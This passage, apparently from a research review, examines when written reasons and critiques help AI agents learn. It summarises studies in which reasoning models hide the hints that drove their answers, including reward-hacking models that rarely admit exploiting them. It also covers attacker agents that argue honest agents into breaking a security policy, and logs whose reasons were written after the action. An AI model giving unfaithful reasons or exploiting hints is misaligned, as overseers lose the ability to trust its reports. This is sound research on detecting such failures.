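1. It finds the rules whose facts are true. If someone is on the bridge and someone else is drowning, both rules apply.
2. It checks whether any available move would satisfy all of them. If not, a higher-priority rule defeats a lower one. If neither has priority, the agent picks one at random.
3. It blocks every move that conflicts with the remaining obligations. An ordinary reinforcement learning policy chooses among the moves that are left.
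4. If a human "moral judge" objects, the judge states what the agent should have done and why. The agent adds that rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rules it had just followed.

Suppose the robot already knows both rules but not which one takes priority, and it waits at the bridge while someone drowns. The judge tells it that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. After that one correction, the robot gives the rescue rule priority in every later conflict of the same kind. With a scalar penalty, it would learn only that waiting was bad.

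Because corrections change the robot's priorities directly, a mistaken correction takes effect as quickly as a correct one. Judges who disagree could also give the robot contradictory rankings, a problem Baum and colleagues leave to future work. They assume that someone has already specified which moves count as "rescue" or "wait" in each situation, which is easy on a small grid and much harder in a conversation.

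### A direct comparison with a single reward

Baum and colleagues ran no experiments, but Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a version of this agent and compared it with one trained on a scalar. The second agent's reward was

$$r = r_{\text{delivery}} + w\,(r_{\text{rescue}} + r_{\text{push}})$$

where $r_{\text{push}}$ is −1 when the agent pushes someone off the bridge. An existing algorithm calculated how large the weight $w$ must be for the best policy to put ethics before the delivery. Considering only the starting position, the answer was 0.53. Considering every position, it was 3.56, because an agent one step from its destination needs a strong incentive to turn back for a rescue.

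The reason-based agent also used rewards to learn how to deliver packages and carry out rescues. The judge's corrections determined only which obligation applied and which took priority. In this experiment, a program played the judge. Each agent then completed 1,000 test runs.

| Agent | Deliveries | Runs with someone in the water | Rescues | People pushed off the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and priorities | 1,000 | 631 | 631 | 44 |
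| Single reward | 1,000 | 874 | 874 | 0 |

The scalar agent did better. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It also went to the spot where people fell in and waited there before delivering its package. The reason-based agent reacted only once someone was in the water, and it pushed people aside because the judge had taught it that rescues come first.

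Dargasz argues that the scalar agent had learned the timing of one map, which it couldn't rely on elsewhere. When the dangerous spot moved, the scalar agent made only 61 rescues, although people fell in during 791 runs. The reason-based agent also did badly, with 99 rescues in 396 such runs. It still set out to rescue people, but its rescue network sent it to the old spot. Because the parts were separate, Dargasz could fix this by retraining only that network, while the scalar agent needed a new weight and complete retraining.

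On a larger map with three bridges and four people, the reason-based agent still worked well, while the algorithm for choosing the scalar agent's weight didn't finish within two hours. The failure is a limitation of this way of designing a reward and doesn't show that scalar rewards in general can't scale.

Fixed priorities can also leave out facts that should matter. Dargasz placed the reason-based agent in the dilemma 1,000 times, with someone blocking the bridge and someone else in the water. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent made 761 rescues and pushed 456 people off the bridge. At 30%, it made 413 rescues and pushed 450. Its rules could not represent the chance that a rescue would fail, so it kept taking the same risk for much less benefit.

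*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to language models, with a therapy assistant as its main example. One module applies explicit rules to determine what kind of action is permissible, such as assessing a patient's risk of self-harm. The language model writes the reply, and a guard checks that it fits the module's decision. A therapist could then challenge a particular rule without retraining the model. The guard still has to determine whether a given reply actually assesses the risk, which a list of rules can't settle by itself.

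## When written reasons are wrong, unused or unhelpful

Well before researchers trained language model agents on critiques, they studied when explanations help a model. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) sorted the methods of the time by the role the explanation plays. It can be a target, which the model learns to write; an input, which the model reads before it answers; or a prior, which restricts what training may produce, for example by fixing in advance which words the model should give weight to. Several teams had used explanations as targets, and their models learned to write coherent explanations without getting better at the task.

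Later methods have done better, but not reliably. For an agent to learn from a written reason, four conditions should hold:

1. **The reason is correct.** If a critic blames the failed booking on the wrong date, the agent may learn to change a date that was fine.
2. **It bears on the decision.** Praise for a polite confirmation message may be true, but it doesn't help the agent choose a fare.
3. **The learner can interpret it.** The words "refund terms" are useless to an agent that can't connect them with the tool that displays fare conditions.
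4. **It is connected to what produced the action.** Suppose the agent took the cheapest fare because the search tool listed it first, but wrote that the customer wanted to save money. Correcting the stated reason may leave the real habit in place.

### A task that requires an explanation

Hase and Bansal built an artificial task in which they could break some of these conditions. Each example is a list of 20 numbers. The first is an index, such as 962, and the second is 1 or 2. The explanation for index 962 is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). If the second number is 1, the model has to say whether the list contains more 80s than 40s. If it is 2, the model compares 17s with 27s.

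The training set had 5,000 lists and 500 indices, each with its own explanation. The model was RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. For each new list, a search component looked up explanations in the training set.

| What the model could read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The list alone | Under 65% |
| The list and full explanations | 98% |
| The list and explanations with every number off by up to 2 | 92% |
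| The list without its index, and full explanations | 55% |
| The list and only the two numbers to compare | About 75% |

Explanations were very valuable here, since training on ten times as many lists without them gave only 87%. But without the index, the search component could no longer find the explanation that applied to a list and gave the model explanations of other rules instead.

The last row is more surprising because that explanation contained exactly the information that mattered. Hase and Bansal point out that people would take the two extra numbers as an instruction, but for the model they only made the list of numbers slightly longer. The full explanations had a form that the model could learn to interpret from the training examples.

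Even full explanations failed when the two comparisons always gave the same answer in training, because the model then had no way to learn which numbers to count for a given explanation. By contrast, Lampinen and colleagues' agents adopted the feature named in their explanations when several features fitted the rewards. The difference may arise because those agents learned to predict the explanations, whereas RoBERTa only read them.

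Hase and Bansal expected language models to get better at interpreting explanations, but they also expected models to have less to learn from explanations as they learned more from pretraining.

### Half a million human explanations

The same method produced no significant improvement on three real datasets with human-written explanations. In e-SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence describes a baby who wants to play with a guitar, the second is "A blonde baby," and the explanation is that not all babies are blonde. In TACRED and SemEval, the model identifies the relation, such as marriage, between two things in a sentence.

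| Dataset | Human explanations | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| TACRED | 169 | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| SemEval | 203 | 76.9% | 76.9% |

Hase and Bansal increased the TACRED training set from 5,000 to 10,000 examples, with no explanations, and accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

It was unclear which condition had failed. The explanation about blonde babies is correct, but a model that has seen thousands of similar pairs can probably work it out, and the explanation doesn't help with a pair of sentences about dogs. These datasets also test single answers rather than sequences of actions. A model has more trouble finding its own mistake in a long task, so an explanation is more useful there.

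An explanation can also mislead a model when it was written for a different problem with similar wording. *From Harm to Help* (2025) examined why worked examples in a prompt sometimes make reasoning models less accurate. When an example shared many words with the new question, models often treated the two as equivalent and copied intermediate steps or the conclusion. Similarly, an agent could misapply a lesson about refundable fares to a customer who mentions refunds but wants the cheapest ticket.

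### Following mistaken reasons

Random mistakes did limited damage in the number task. When every number was shifted at random by up to 2 in either direction, only 4% of explanations had both relevant numbers right, yet accuracy stayed at 92%. The model could read several explanations of the same rule, and their errors partly cancelled out. The correct numbers also appeared in the list, which probably helped the model recover them.

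A critic's repeated mistakes don't cancel out. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction makes answers worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model it corrects, particularly with small models. Feedback from a program avoids this problem, but a model can still attribute an accurate error message to the wrong line of code.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) measured how far a bad argument can sway agents that would otherwise decide correctly. Groups of 12 agents, all running Llama-3.1-8B, acted as security analysts. Each agent chose whether to escalate or dismiss an alert, and remembered its last five encounters with other agents. The prompt promised points for matching a partner's choice.

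In one test, a written policy prohibited dismissing an alert when an audit record was missing, and one was missing. Six of the agents were attackers that always chose to dismiss the alert.

| Attackers | Average probability that an honest agent dismissed the alert |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| Six, giving no reasons | 1.1% |
| Six, giving a persuasive reason | 4.9% |

The attackers' choices alone had almost no effect, but adding an argument more than quadrupled the probability that agents would break the rule. Even then, the agents mostly followed the policy. They were much easier to influence when no rule settled the matter. When an alert was ambiguous and honest agents couldn't see each other's reasons, three attackers with arguments raised the probability of dismissal by 21 points. Those attackers also had the title of senior expert, which may have helped.

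The agents only read these arguments and did not train on them. A critic that repeats a plausible mistake during training could have a more lasting effect, since the mistake would stay in the agent's weights after the critic is gone. Misled judges pose a similar risk when their scores are used as rewards.

### Reasoning traces from the wrong maze

A written reason can also improve performance even if the learner doesn't use its content. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The models started from random weights, with no earlier training on language or mazes.

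The reasoning traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. Each line of a trace records a square that the algorithm considered, the distance traveled to reach it and an estimate of the distance left. A program can therefore check every line of a trace that the model writes, which is rarely possible with ordinary prose.

For the main test, the researchers shuffled the traces. Every maze kept its correct path, but the trace before the path described a search through a different maze. The researchers trained each model on 500,000 examples and then tested it on new mazes of the same type.

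| Text before the path in training | Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| Trace for the same maze | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Trace for another maze | 83.3% | 89.1% |

Models trained on irrelevant traces did at least as well as those trained on correct ones. When the models trained on irrelevant traces solved a maze, the trace they wrote was never valid. On a second type of cave that was absent from training, the cave-trained models scored 95.4% if they had been trained on irrelevant traces and 62.1% if they had been trained on correct ones.

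The traces helped, since the model without them solved only 10% of the mazes, but the benefit didn't depend on the information in them about the maze. This is possibly because writing more text gives a model more computation before it gives a path. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the extra text may work like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can make sense of it.

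### Structure and content in mathematics

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, ran a similar test with a pretrained model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long mathematics solutions written by another model. They then damaged the solutions in various ways and repeated the training.

| Training solutions | Average accuracy on four math benchmarks |
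|---|---|
| *Before training* | 56.7% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed, with their sentences | 63.0% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |

Li and colleagues found that wrong answers and wrong digits in the training examples did little harm up to a point, but putting the steps in the wrong order eliminated the whole gain. They conclude that structure matters more than content. When they deleted two thirds of the steps, the model still learned to write much longer answers full of words like "wait", but its accuracy fell below its level before training.

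Accuracy collapsed when every digit was random, so the content still mattered. A solution that ends in a wrong answer may also contain many correct steps. The model had already learned a lot of mathematics, and from the demonstrations it mainly learned to work at length and check its work. Removing the sentences that expressed doubt lowered the score by 3.3 points, a milder effect than suppressing doubt had in some self-distillation experiments.

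Other work separates the words of a trace from its intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reduced models' written working to numbers and symbols, with little effect on performance. On this account, the text mostly stores results. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues more generally that reasoning tokens carry information from one step of computation to the next, and that reading them as English can give a false idea of what they do.

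### Why critiques of a specific failure may be different

These experiments concern reasoning traces, and there are good reasons not to extend their conclusions to critiques.

A maze contains everything needed to find the path, and each training example included the correct path whether or not its trace made sense. But if the airline in the refundable booking has an unusual refund rule, the critique may be the only training text that mentions it. Swapping that critique for one about a hotel would then remove the rule from the training data.

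A model also writes a new trace each time it answers, so it can benefit from the extra computation even if the words are meaningless. Because a critique is usually absent at test time, it can help only through what the agent learned from it, so its content matters more.

Experiments that shuffled explanations or feedback mostly support this distinction. Lampinen and colleagues' agents gained nothing from explanations of other rooms, and Feedback Descent designed worse molecules when it was given explanations written about other molecules. The shuffled-solution test in self-distillation is an exception, but it used complete solutions rather than critiques. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent of the maze experiment for agents, training one agent on critiques of its own failures and another on critiques of another agent's failures.

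### Stated reasons that leave out the cause

The fourth condition concerns faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the action. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they introduce a possible cause and check whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as an answer that an expert supposedly prefers. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should include the hint as a reason.

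In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long trace is not evidence of faithfulness. When a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, it usually mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

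In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test with 12 open models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. Models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. Model family and training method predicted the acknowledgment rate better than size did, which suggests that developers can influence it.

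In a simpler keyword count, the model acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of its private reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of its final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, although a short answer would leave out much of the working anyway. Either way, a developer who collects rationales from final answers will often miss what caused the choice.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers classify a trace. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so comparisons between studies are unreliable. The rates also vary with the type of hint. In Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, which Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is unfortunate for training, because a learner most needs to know what helped.

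Unfaithful rationales can still be useful to a learner. If an agent picks the refundable fare because of a hint but cites the refund terms as its reason, the explanation misstates why the agent made that choice but is still correct as advice. Unfaithful rationales are more dangerous to people who use them to predict what the agent will do next.

### A log that misrepresents decisions

In Magistrali and Shani's experiment, the recorded reasons sometimes had no connection with the actions. The model wrote an answer and a one-sentence reason, but the researchers then drew the action separately, using the probabilities the model had assigned to dismissing and escalating. If the model gave dismissal a probability of 60% and wrote a reason for dismissing, the separate draw would still select escalation about 36% of the time under the experiment's settings.

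When agents could see each other's reasons, an agent's action contradicted the one its reason argued for in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions. The researchers discarded those reasons. The model wrote a replacement that fitted the action in 11.0% of all decisions, and the other 16.2% were recorded without a reason.

About one in eight of the reasons in the final log is a justification that the model wrote after a random draw had chosen the action. Someone reading the log would still find that the actions and reasons agree. An agent trained on it would learn to defend choices that no reasoning had produced.

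The contradictions Magistrali and Shani report came from the way the experiment selected actions. An agent that carries out the action it has written down wouldn't have them. The problem could arise in any system that overrides an agent's choice, for example with a safety filter, and then asks the model to explain the result. If developers recorded whether each reason came before or after the action, they could exclude reasons written afterward from training.

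### Better moves, less reliable analysis

Training on outcomes alone can weaken the connection between reasons and actions. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on updating software documentation. In 33.1% of 1,267 attempts, the agent missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. The paper suggests that coarse rewards may be partly responsible, and cites a study in which outcome-only training made intermediate reasoning less accurate and less consistent.

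The main experiment in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is about chess. The researchers first fine-tuned two models to write an analysis in a fixed format, listing candidate moves with a likely continuation and an estimated chance of winning for each. They then applied GRPO in two versions. One rewarded only the chosen move, while the other also had a program check the claims in the analysis against a chess engine.

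| Model | Training | Best move chosen | Error in estimated chance of winning | Move agrees with own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rewards for moves | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rewards for moves and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Rewards for moves | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
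| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Rewards for moves and claims | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

When rewarded only for their moves, both models played far better, but their analysis got worse. In 69% of positions, the Llama model did not choose the move that its own analysis rated highest. Checking the claims repaired the analysis but hardly changed how often the models found the best move. Even when the move and the analysis agree, the analysis may not be faithful, because a model could choose a move first and then give it the highest rating.

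The paper's mathematics results are less clear. After training on final answers, the answer matched the written reasoning 62.1% of the time, down from 82.1%. The share of correct steps rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%, although the abstract states that the arithmetic got worse. The summary in *DOGBENCH* therefore fits chess better than mathematics. Liu and colleagues didn't train any of the agents they tested, so the link to careless documentation is a hypothesis.

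GRPO had mixed effects in the maze experiments too. For the model trained on correct traces of cave-like mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on mazes without loops, almost all traces stayed valid. Outcome rewards give a model no direct incentive to keep its reasoning accurate, though they don't always damage it. Rewarding how stated reasons look can also make them less informative.

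### Checks that expose these failures

A higher score after training on written reasons doesn't reveal whether the agent learned from them. Some fairly simple changes to an experiment can.

| Check | What to change | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled reasons | Pair each attempt with a reason written for another attempt | The agent does just as well |
| Removed reasons | Keep the corrected actions but delete the reasons | The agent does just as well |
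| False reasons | Give the agent a plausible but wrong reason | It follows the false reason as readily as a true one |
| Held-out tasks | Test on tasks that were absent from training | The improvement disappears |
| Equal budgets | Give the baseline the same attempts, computing power and information | The improvement disappears |

The result can depend on how many of the reasons are shuffled. Valmeekam and colleagues found that shuffling a small share of the maze traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as they shuffled more, eventually matching or exceeding its original level. A model can apparently adapt more easily to text that is always irrelevant than to text that is sometimes relevant. A developer who shuffled only a few critiques might therefore conclude that their content was essential, even though shuffling all of them would suggest that it wasn't.

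Removing reasons also shortens the text, so a fair comparison may need filler. Magistrali and Shani replaced their agents' reasons with the same number of random words. An earlier test had suggested that seeing honest agents' reasons protects a group from attackers. In the new test, real reasons reduced the attackers' effect, but they also made agents more likely to dismiss the alert when there were no attackers. Under attack, groups that read real reasons reached a sustained majority for dismissal 39 rounds earlier, on average, than groups that read random words. They also reached it earlier, on average, than groups that saw no reasons, and the random-word comparison suggests that the extra text alone wasn't responsible. There were only six pairs of runs.

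A comparison at equal budget should include the cost of writing the reasons. In Hase and Bansal's number task, 5,000 examples with explanations beat 50,000 without them, so explanations would have been worth buying even if each explained example cost ten times as much as a plain one. On TACRED, the money for explanations would have been better spent on more examples.
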